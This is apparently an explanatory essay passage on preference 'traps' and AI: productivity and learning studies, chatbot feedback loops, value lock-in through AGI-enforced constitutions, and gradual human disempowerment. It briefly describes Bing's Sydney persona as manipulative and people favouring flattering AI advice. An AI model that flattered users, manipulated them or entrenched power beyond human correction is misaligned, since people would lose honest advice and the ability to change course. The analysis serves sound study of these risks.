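The gain was even smaller by the time software reached its users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data cannot show which, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves.

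These figures show a much smaller benefit than the increase in lines of code suggests. Releases still rose, so on this evidence the developers who adopted the tools were not in a trap. But a company could make a costly mistake if it based its budget on lines of code.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that openly made a proxy its target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during that period.

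By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't reaching the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, which began when each developer started using AI, not when the order came. The share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat. The researchers conclude that the work was real. They attribute a rise of about 46% to AI, but could not measure the new code's value.

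This is the best evidence here that a proxy can remain a good measure after it becomes a target, at least for ten months. The company was keen on AI tools and did not limit their use, so other companies may do less well.

The count of merged changes does not show what happened to code review. Each reviewer now had about twice as many changes to check, and the company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Software can work well without such comments, but the company can undo only the faults that somebody notices, and people were reading less of the code. Developers also learn how a system works partly by reviewing changes to it. If they are losing that knowledge, the harm might not appear until something breaks, which would be masking by delay.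 So far the study shows a benefit in output and a change in behavior, but no measured harm.

### Learning that feels good

Students face a version of the same problem, because they can take a finished assignment or a pleasant lesson as a sign that they have learned something. In a Stanford University review of November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched 1,686 papers for studies that could show cause and effect, and found 52. Students often reported better experiences with AI even when they had learned no more than others. In the notation for traps, *A* went up and *Q* stayed the same, which is harmless unless the preferred method costs more or replaces something better.

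The evidence of harm comes mainly from studies of students who let AI do the work. Brazilian undergraduates who had AI help with a presentation finished sooner but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In an American study by Contractor and Reyes, college students who mostly used AI to draft their essays wrote better essays while they had it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote without it.

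Rismanchian and colleagues came closest to answering both of the biologist's questions. They used records from an online mathematics platform where some problems were plain text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time practicing the text problems than the graph problems, and then did worse on the text problems by comparison in supervised tests. The researchers did not see anyone paste a question, but it is hard to think of another reason for this difference. Even so, some of these students may have known that they were skipping the practice, and any who cared only about handing in the homework were not misled.

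Students who use AI to explain material or guide their practice often do better. Two studies found that American college students who learned unfamiliar material with a general chatbot scored higher on tests taken without it. Heldreth and colleagues gave American high school students either an interactive AI tool or a digital textbook, and those with the tool both enjoyed it more and remembered more several days later. According to Walker and colleagues, nobody has yet shown whether such gains last much longer than a week.

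### A feedback loop between people and chatbots

All of these comparisons need people who do things differently, and a society needs such people to notice its mistakes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether chatbots could reduce that variety. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, the models influence what people think, and developers then train new models on the result. The researchers hypothesize that this loop will eventually make a population settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real use.

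In the mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a new, imperfect measurement at every step and becomes more confident as the measurements add up. People also consult the AI, whose opinion is a blend of theirs. Let *h* be a person's confidence, *a* the AI's confidence and *e* the evidence the person has gathered alone. Leaving out any measurements that the AI makes for itself,

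*a* = λ₁(*N* − 1)*h* and then *h* = *e* + λ₂*a*,

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. People treat the AI as an independent source, but part of what it tells them is their own earlier opinion. Each trip around the loop therefore counts old evidence again and multiplies the confidence that came from it by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone ends up at the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in the early opinions grows exponentially, while fresh evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never reach the correct value. With 100 people, the threshold is at λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1. If both were 0.2, confidence in the early opinions would quadruple on every trip.

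In this theorem, "false" means only that the group settles on a value that is not exactly right. If 100 people pooled their first measurements, the error might be tiny. The greater danger is that the group could no longer respond if its first opinions were badly biased or the world changed. The theorem's condition is also harder to meet in practice than in the model, because people give each individual less weight as a crowd grows, they check facts, and an AI system can learn from sources other than its users' opinions.

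For the simulation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on four questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and summarized them, and the 100 then revised their views. On each question, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by staying on the Supreme Court, opinions started in two camps and averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was near 0.9.

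The simulation shows that such a loop can destroy variety, but it does not closely match the mathematics. A loop that only repeated the group's first opinions should have kept the average near 0.5. The shift to 0.9 suggests that the language model itself contributed to the change, and because one model played every part, any bias would have affected all the simulated people at once. They also never received new evidence about the question.

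### What the usage data show

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real life using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity by picking random pairs of concepts and finding the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. If most pairs share only a very large branch, people are writing about many unrelated things.

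They first tested whether diversity fell over time. It fell among GPT-4 users, but the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. They then tested whether the trend turned downward whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could examine, two for GPT-3.5-turbo and one for GPT-4. Other measures mostly agreed, although one showed the trend turning upward at the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch.

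Besides a feedback loop, the drops could reflect a change in the mix of users or people moving certain tasks from one model to the other. The researchers doubt that rival companies' chatbots were responsible, because those companies did not release their models on the same dates. They also repeated the test within individuals, following the most active 1% of users and adjusting for time, language and other factors. Diversity fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

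A new version could also lead users to write about different things because it is better or worse at particular tasks or refuses different requests. That would produce a drop on the date the version changed, even if the model had not absorbed anyone's opinions. The records don't show what the new versions learned from users, so that half of the loop is an assumption. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomized experiments.

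People also type only a small part of what they think into a chatbot. The records show a change in behavior that fits the hypothesis, but not that anyone came to believe something false or that a narrower set of beliefs would be hard to widen again.

### Scientists who use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI and found 310,957. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the AI in those papers is largely older machine learning, such as programs that classify images.

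Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it began leading projects 1.4 years sooner. These differences may arise because able or well-funded scientists were quicker to adopt AI, though the advantage remained in comparisons of people with similar early careers.

As a group, the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and found that a sample of AI papers spanned 4.63% less of that space than a sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which may mean that many people were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results. The main reason seems to be that researchers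 who use AI gather in areas with plentiful data, where it works best.

A scientist who moves to a topic with plenty of data is not necessarily making a mistake. The move brings more papers and citations, and one scientist staying behind would do little to keep science broad. Like the fishing crews, these scientists are in a social trap. Universities and funders could be making a different error if they use citations to judge how much a field is discovering, since citations per scientist can rise while the field as a whole narrows.

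The narrowing is modest. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. A narrower focus is also not always bad, because several teams working on one problem can check each other's results and may solve it sooner.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favorable. It reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, especially when scientists adapt the methods to their own field instead of importing them unchanged. This is compatible with research narrowing overall, since each paper can contain something new while the papers together concentrate in fewer areas. If research is narrowing, questions with little data are the most likely to be neglected. According to Hao and colleagues, these include questions about how natural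 phenomena began.

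## Whether AI could make a mistaken course permanent

People could still undo most of the harms researchers have found in AI systems so far. A company can bring back human reviewers, and a student who let a chatbot draft essays can go back to drafting their own. Animals have fewer ways out of a trap. A trapped population usually adapts or dies out, although many of those that Fletcher and colleagues simulated survived with their bad preference. A civilization might also survive on a bad course for a very long time if something supported it and kept its preferences from changing.

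Societies already get stuck without AI, through arms races and costly investments, as the Stockholm group's list of traps shows. Some philosophers and AI researchers think AI could keep a society on one course far longer than any of these traps could.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which a course has become very hard or impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world locks in at some moment if people had good reason to be uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and much less reason afterward. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can.) Values lock in globally when every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than was once possible and is very unlikely to adopt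 any from outside that set.

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He points out that a society can count as locked in even if its rulers could change it, as long as they never will. He therefore prefers the term "path dependence", which means that the outcome depends on events that could easily have gone another way. He looks for events whose effects would last for much of civilization's future and predictably make that future better or worse.

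MacAskill answers the objection that, short of extinction, the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. History seems to support the objection, since empires and religions have kept rising and falling. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows only that past change need not continue. To show that change might stop, he has to identify what has kept societies changing and how technology could remove it.

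| What has kept values changing | What might stop it |
|---|---|
| Institutions stray from their founders' aims | AI systems that enforce a fixed constitution |
| Rulers die | Indefinite lifespans, or digital copies of a ruler |
| Children grow up with values of their own | The design of new beings to hold chosen values |
| People change their minds | Precise editing of one's own beliefs and preferences |
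| Rivals compete and conquer | A single dominant power, or territory that nobody can conquer |
| Inventions and disasters upset plans | Better forecasting, and few inventions left to make |

### How AI could preserve a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supply the technical argument for AI-enforced institutions, which MacAskill retells. Suppose that one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It could proceed in four steps:

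1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI in unclear cases and to stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that AIs which have gone on learning still hold the same goals.

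No past regime could reload its founders. American judges argue over what James Madison meant, and MacAskill compares reloading a founder to calling up Madison's ghost and asking him.

Storage is the easy part. If each of ten sites has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the others replace any lost copy, the chance that all ten lose theirs in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. This assumes the losses are independent, which would not be true if one enemy attacked every site.

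Giving an AGI the right goal is much harder than preserving the goal it has. Developers can copy today's models perfectly, but they cannot reliably give a model exactly the goals they intend. If they failed to notice a mistake, copying the AGI would preserve a goal that nobody had chosen.

The procedure does not require a world government. A single country could use it at home, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks such verification would be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI's goals from its weights.

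### Long lives, designed minds and distant stars

Several other technologies could preserve values even without a written constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped aging would have a similar but weaker effect, since the people in power when it arrived might still be in power thousands of years later.

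Even rulers who die could choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs, whose makers will decide what they prefer, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator would then not need secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. Well-meaning people could cause a similar problem. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral progress works the same way, a generation could end it by designing its successors to share its morals.

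People might also edit their own minds. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubting his religion, and social pressure might lead many others to make their hatred of some unpopular view unshakable. Some of these changes would remove any wish to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire.

A population that someone had designed to love its regime would not be trapped by the standard of its present preferences. It might even approve of the regime after long reflection, because its reflection would start from the values it was given. To call it trapped, one has to appeal to its well-being or to what people would have wanted before the redesign.

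Foreign rivals have often ended regimes that were secure at home, but a single dominant power would have none. MacAskill thinks that a world dictator would also be less likely to reconsider, because nobody could make him answer an opposing argument, and that the people most likely to become one are unusually likely to be cruel.

Even without a single winner, power could stop changing hands if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled them first or bought them at auction could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, carrying an AGI and tiny robots, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If so, space could be divided up soon after AI speeds up technological progress.

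A regime might also become permanent in stages. Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the regime's risk of losing power shrinks. Suppose the risk is 10% in each term. The regime's chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, is then 35%, and it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. People could therefore lose the chance to change course while the regime still looked temporary.

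### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. In the simplest case, the future will be either excellent or worthless, and the odds today are even. A fall of a third would then mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would put the chance of an excellent future at about 79% or about 21%, so either outcome would still be possible.

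He thinks most of the fall will come from events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He also thinks extinction is less final than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilization. If no species on Earth did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe.

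His first reason for the figure of a third, which he does not derive from a model, is how soon AGI may arrive. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a Forethought summary, he put the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years at more than one in three. In such an explosion, AI capability would grow so fast that a small lead could make one country or alliance dominant. The upheaval would also give leaders good reasons for surveillance, such as the threat of new biological weapons, and longer lives would give them more to gain from keeping power.

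Finally, MacAskill argues that people with power have usually tried to entrench it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Such cases are good evidence that leaders will try to lock in their values, but they don't show that the attempts are likely to succeed. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but within a few years her half-sister Elizabeth I had banned the Catholic Mass. MacAskill's argument depends on AI removing the obstacles that made such attempts fail, and even people who share his outlook have found this hard to establish. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case that this century could shape the far future.

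### Institutions that stop needing people

Most of MacAskill's mechanisms involve someone who wants to keep control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the power to change course without anyone intending it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. A creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook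 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI can do the work of the taxpayers, officials, soldiers and believers, that influence disappears. This would remove a feedback that now corrects errors. In a hypothetical case, a government adopts a policy that leaves its people too ill or demoralized to work well, and their output falls by a fifth. If taxes on their work supply 90% of its revenue, the government loses 18% of its income and has a strong reason to reconsider. If those taxes supply 5%, and taxes on AI companies supply the rest, it loses 1%. The people suffer equally in both cases, but the government has much less financial reason to reconsider in the second.

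Economic growth could become a false cue in the same way. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of GDP had stayed around 60% for over a century. Growth has therefore usually meant that people were producing and buying more. An economy in which AI companies mostly bought from one another could grow quickly while people could afford less land and energy than before. A government that still judged its success by growth would, like the beetle, be following a cue that was no longer reliable.

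Other parts of the process are social traps. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a rival that has replaced its own. Attempts to fix one system can also put more strain on another. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on it for income, and it no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain comfortable but can no longer direct events, and a worst outcome in which they cannot afford to live.

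Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed educated workers, and the investment in education helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so good institutions may outlast the need that helped produce them, at least for some decades. Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything else, though, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need them at all.

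There is less evidence about culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models later took on the character after a few lines of prompting. This suggests a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily, although people did much of the spreading in this case.

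### Would the goals stay fixed?

Robin Hanson, who argues that human culture is drifting, doubts that AI would stop the drift. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that a long life does not produce stable values. Companies, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and individuals change too. Software can be copied forever, but programmers know that it "consistently rots".

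The history of organizations supports Hanson, but all of them consisted of people, who age, leave and misremember. Exact copying removes those causes of drift. But software usually rots because the systems around it change while the program stays the same, and an AI that guarded a constitution could have a similar problem. A fresh copy of the original would have no information about the centuries since its training, so someone would have to brief it, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its rulings. If it learned about the new world by itself, it might change as it learned, which is what the reloading was meant to prevent.

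Researchers could test part of this by letting copies of a model learn for a long time in different surroundings and then measuring how far their goals had moved apart. This would show whether drift slows, speeds up or stays constant, which matters because even a small constant risk ends a regime eventually. A risk of 0.1% a year would end half of all such regimes within about 700 years.

### Would competition continue?

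Stable values matter less if whoever holds them cannot defeat rivals. Hanson says this kind of victory seems possible only if a single AI improves itself so quickly that it soon outstrips the rest of the world, which he has long doubted will happen. He finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Until recently, he notes, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. Its rule might therefore not be permanent, but people could still live under a bad regime until then.

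The economist Tyler Cowen is also skeptical. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he calls the disempowerment paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but expects "checks and balances forever". He points out that one person has always been almost powerless against the rest of society acting together, yet society hardly ever unites in this way. He thinks American and Chinese AIs are just as unlikely to conspire with each other, and that cheap copies of models such as China's DeepSeek will spread ownership widely.

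This is a better reply to the prospect of a world dictator than to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not require AIs to conspire. Companies can all replace their workers while still competing with one another. MacAskill's 2025 essay also relies less on a single runaway AI than Hanson's review suggests, since treaties or easily defended star systems could make a balance between several powers permanent. A reader of his summary asked whether natural selection would resume among immortal rivals. It would if they could take one another's resources, but not if defense always won. In the past, castles and trenches favored defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, so MacAskill's argument requires technology to reach a limit while defense still has the advantage.

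Competition can also continue without correcting a mistake. Hanson describes a second way that values could settle, in which rivals compete until the fittest values become the most common. This could lead to the outcome in Bostrom's outsourcer scenario, where more efficient rivals eliminate everyone who keeps a conscious life. Selection would remove goals that weaken their holders, but it might also remove much of what people would want on reflection.

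### Would owning the machines be enough?

Tom Davidson gives the fullest criticism of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he describes as very rough. He accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that the income from AI would by default go to the humans who own the machines. If AIs earned wages, competition among easily copied workers might keep those wages close to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would still decide which films, companions and ideas succeeded, even if AI produced them all.

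Davidson thinks this would leave power in very few hands. He considers it coherent that everyone could lose power even if AI systems did what their developers intended, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended). This reply leaves much of the worry about permanence in place, because a small group that owned everything might be as hard to remove as a machine. MacAskill counts concentrated power among the causes of lock-in.

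Ownership has not always kept owners in power, either. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but Parliament decides how to spend it. Kings gave up that power only after a civil war and a revolution, though, so this example doesn't show that rulers lose control without noticing.

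### Would people see the mistake and act?

Davidson thinks AI could make mistakes easier to correct. Leaders and citizens could ask truthful, highly intelligent AI advisers where current policies would lead. Only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each would have reason to keep its promises. The problem would also develop slowly enough for people to study it as it emerged. Meanwhile, millions of AIs, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans, could work on making AI more trustworthy. Unlike the bison that followed one another onto farmland, people could see whom AI had harmed, and Davidson expects them to copy those who are visibly flourishing instead.

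He adds that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If he is right, people could undervalue trustworthy AI because giving up control looks dangerous, and a rule that kept humans in charge forever would make that mistake permanent.

But advice helps only those who want it. Davidson tries to improve the argument he is criticizing and finds the result more convincing than he expected. In his version, people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify this preference. Those who see the danger dislike the new technology, use less of it and so control a shrinking share of the economy. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering advice more highly than criticism, which is a short-term version of the same preference. Their participants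 never had to choose with their savings or their government at stake, so nobody yet knows whether people would still prefer flattery when honest advice was worth a great deal.

Better knowledge can also help rulers stay in power. MacAskill expects AI to advise them on how to do so, and expects better forecasts to help them avoid the errors that used to bring regimes down. AI therefore makes correction easier only if the people harmed by a mistake can get honest advice and have enough power to act on it. Davidson's case is strongest for the years before power becomes concentrated, when both conditions are more likely to hold.

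### Lock-in that protects something good

Lock-in is not always bad. The framers of the American Constitution tried to make some of their values hard to remove, and a modified form of them has lasted more than 250 years. MacAskill imagines that those values could persist far longer if the United States led in AI and built them into AI-enforced institutions. That would be a dead-end trajectory only if it failed by the chosen standard and closed off something better.

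Hanson quotes *What We Owe the Future*, in which MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" where people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. MacAskill suggests protecting free speech, limiting how dominant any one country can become and perhaps spending centuries on a "long reflection" before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits could also make its own values permanent. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. He also suspects that many supporters of regulation already believe they know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

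A law that protects free speech and elections leaves later generations more able to discover and repeal a bad policy than a law that fixes what people must believe, but the difference is one of degree. MacAskill warns that a world that committed itself only to minimal moral rules might end up committed to much more. Any power to repeal a bad rule could also allow a future tyrant to repeal a good one. A time limit reduces the risk of keeping a bad rule but increases the risk of losing a good one. For example, an AI-enforced treaty that expired after thirty years could prevent a war without binding people for a million years, but the countries would have to negotiate again when it ended.

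## Warning signs and how far they apply to a civilization

People can leave a bad course most easily before it becomes permanent, so it would help to recognize a trap early. Robertson and Blumstein give conservation workers a list of symptoms in animals that should raise suspicion of a trap, drawing on the signs of preference that Robertson and Hutto described in 2006.

### Symptoms in animals

The most common symptom is a shrinking population, because trapped animals die sooner or leave fewer young. The decline may appear far from the trap, as in simulations by Delibes and colleagues, because newcomers from good habitat replace the animals that die in the trap. Robertson and Blumstein expect this masking especially in species that travel easily and where the trap is much more attractive than the alternatives.

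Animals may crowd around a trap, since they compete hardest for whatever attracts them most. But if older or stronger animals defend territories, a few of them may occupy the trap and force the young and weak into better habitat, which then becomes more crowded. Robertson and Hutto describe an experiment in which Weldon and Haddad created habitat patches with different amounts of edge for indigo buntings, songbirds that like the edges of forests. Older males favored the patches with more edge and returned to them more reliably. Birds there raised fewer young, presumably because the edges also attracted nest predators, so a young male kept out of those patches could do better elsewhere.

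An animal's attachment to a new man-made object is a warning sign because the cues the animal follows evolved without that object. For example, endangered bark beetles lay their eggs in piles of cut timber, and the offspring die when the logs go through the sawmill.

A trapped animal may also fail to respond to a threatening change because the change has not affected the cues it relies on. Songbirds still settle near noisy natural gas plants, although the noise causes them stress and they have fewer young. Young African penguins still swim to cold water rich in chlorophyll, which normally has plenty of sardines and anchovies, although overfishing has removed most of the fish.

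Finally, animals may migrate, breed or go dormant at unusual times. Many insects go dormant in response to day length, but warm weather speeds up their growth and can shift them to a riskier schedule.

### From suspicion to proof

Robertson and Blumstein warn that these behaviors are "not necessarily diagnostic" of a trap. An animal that changes its habits may be coping well with new conditions. For example, a bird that migrates earlier than its ancestors did may be wasting its effort or arriving in time for an earlier spring.

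They therefore recommend four steps. Biologists first suspect a trap because of its symptoms. Next they confirm it by measuring both preference and fitness. Then they estimate how much the trap slows the population's growth, since a weak trap may matter less than hunting or disease. If the trap is serious, they look for the cue that causes it, which they need to know to change the animals' behavior.

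Many researchers have stopped at the first step. In 2006 Robertson and Hutto reviewed 45 papers that claimed to have found an ecological trap or that others had cited as finding one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all the criteria for a trap. Eighteen relied on the density of animals, nests or territories. Five used artificial nests, which can show where predators take eggs but not where a bird would have chosen to nest. Many of the 45 studies had other aims, so the result reflects how people cited them more than the quality of the work.

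Even a measured loss can mislead if the study is short. Robertson and Hutto point out that a choice that lowers survival or reproduction for one season may be beneficial over a lifetime. A study that followed students for only a week after they started using AI would have a similar problem.

### Possible counterparts in a society

Neither pair of biologists applies the list to human societies. The human counterparts below are inferences from the animal symptoms, and finding one would at most be a reason to investigate.

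| Symptom in animals | Possible counterpart in a society that uses AI | Does anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers fall | Births, health or well-being decline as AI use grows | Statistical offices track all three, but this doesn't isolate the effect of AI |
| Animals crowd around one option | More people spend more of their time with AI | Yes, through surveys and usage records |
| Dominant animals do worse than subordinates | People with the most freedom to choose use AI most and fare worse | Surveys can compare use by income, but the long-term outcomes are missing |
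| Animals seek out new man-made objects | People turn to chatbots for company, or refuse to work without AI | Yes, in surveys and some experiments |
| Animals ignore a new danger | Institutions go on using a system after learning that it does harm | Mostly case by case |
| Life events change their timing | People start work, marry or have children at different ages | Yes, but many other causes affect the figures |

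Falling birth rates illustrate the problem with the first row. Birth rates are among the best-measured figures in the world, but their decline began long before chatbots, so AI cannot have started it. The harm may also appear somewhere other than where people use AI. Suppose people stop asking questions on an online forum because a chatbot answers faster, and the experts who kept the forum going gradually leave. The chatbot's usage figures would look excellent, and only someone who also watched the forum would see the decline.

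Crowding is easy to measure. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that about a quarter used chatbots every day. But 38% of those with jobs used them for tasks at work, where an employer may have made the choice. This parallels the biologists' objection that animals may crowd into a place because others have pushed them there. One adult in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share for companionship. These figures roughly measure attachment but don't show whether those people had anyone else to talk to.

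People's refusal to give something up is a better measure of their attachment to it. Robertson and Hutto treat an animal's loyalty to a site as evidence that it prefers the site. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in February that many software developers did not want to take part in a study that required them to do half their work without AI, although it paid $50 an hour. One developer said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. This is good evidence of preference, but METR thinks AI was probably making these developers faster, so people can be strongly attached to something that does benefit them.

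People's response to danger is harder to interpret. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a guide to the Stockholm group's fourteen traps, comes close to making this comparison. It describes failures such as algorithmic bias as well documented but rarely enough to change how people deploy AI, though it gives no figure for how rarely. A researcher could measure how long practice takes to change after the first good evidence of a harm, and whether that delay is growing.

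People can see a danger in something and still use it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 49% of adults use chatbots and 40% think AI will hurt society. Some people probably do both. They would be in a social trap if they reason that by giving up a useful tool they would lose its benefits and do almost nothing for society.

Some of the broader symptoms have no good indicator. Globaia charts a worldwide trend for most of the fourteen traps but found no defensible data series for three: growth for its own sake, short-termism and the loss of local ties. For the trap it calls simplification, it tracks how much national diets differ. A decline in that variety may itself be a warning, because it leaves fewer alternatives to compare.

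### Slower recovery as a warning

Some researchers look for a warning sign that does not depend on knowing which cue has failed. As a population nears certain kinds of threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern they call critical slowing down.

Suppose that a fraction λ of any departure from a population's normal size remains one year later, and that each year adds a random disturbance with variance σ². The population's size then varies around the normal level with variance

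σ² / (1 − λ²).

If λ is 0.5, 12.5% of a disturbance remains after three years. If λ is 0.9, 73% remains, and the variance is about four times as large because new disturbances add to old ones. An observer can look for these larger, longer-lasting fluctuations in a simple record of numbers.

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) tested this with baker's yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbors have broken down, and a sparse population may be unable to sustain itself. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population to fresh medium, which had the same effect as killing the rest. Moving a smaller fraction brought a population closer to collapse, and when they moved less than about 1 part in 1,600, every population died out.

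They measured at least 46 populations over five days at each of several dilutions. Closer to the threshold, the relative size of the fluctuations rose more than fourfold, and their typical duration grew from under two days to more than a week. After a day in salty medium, populations at low dilutions recovered, while those at higher dilutions, nearer the threshold, went extinct. Dai and colleagues note that a population can lose this resilience without a large drop in numbers beforehand, so slow recovery could reveal a danger that can't be seen from population size alone.

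*Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* offers some support from a field experiment. Researchers cleared patches of seagrass on the coast of Mauritania, and the patches recovered six times more slowly high on the shore, where the plants dry out more, than lower down.

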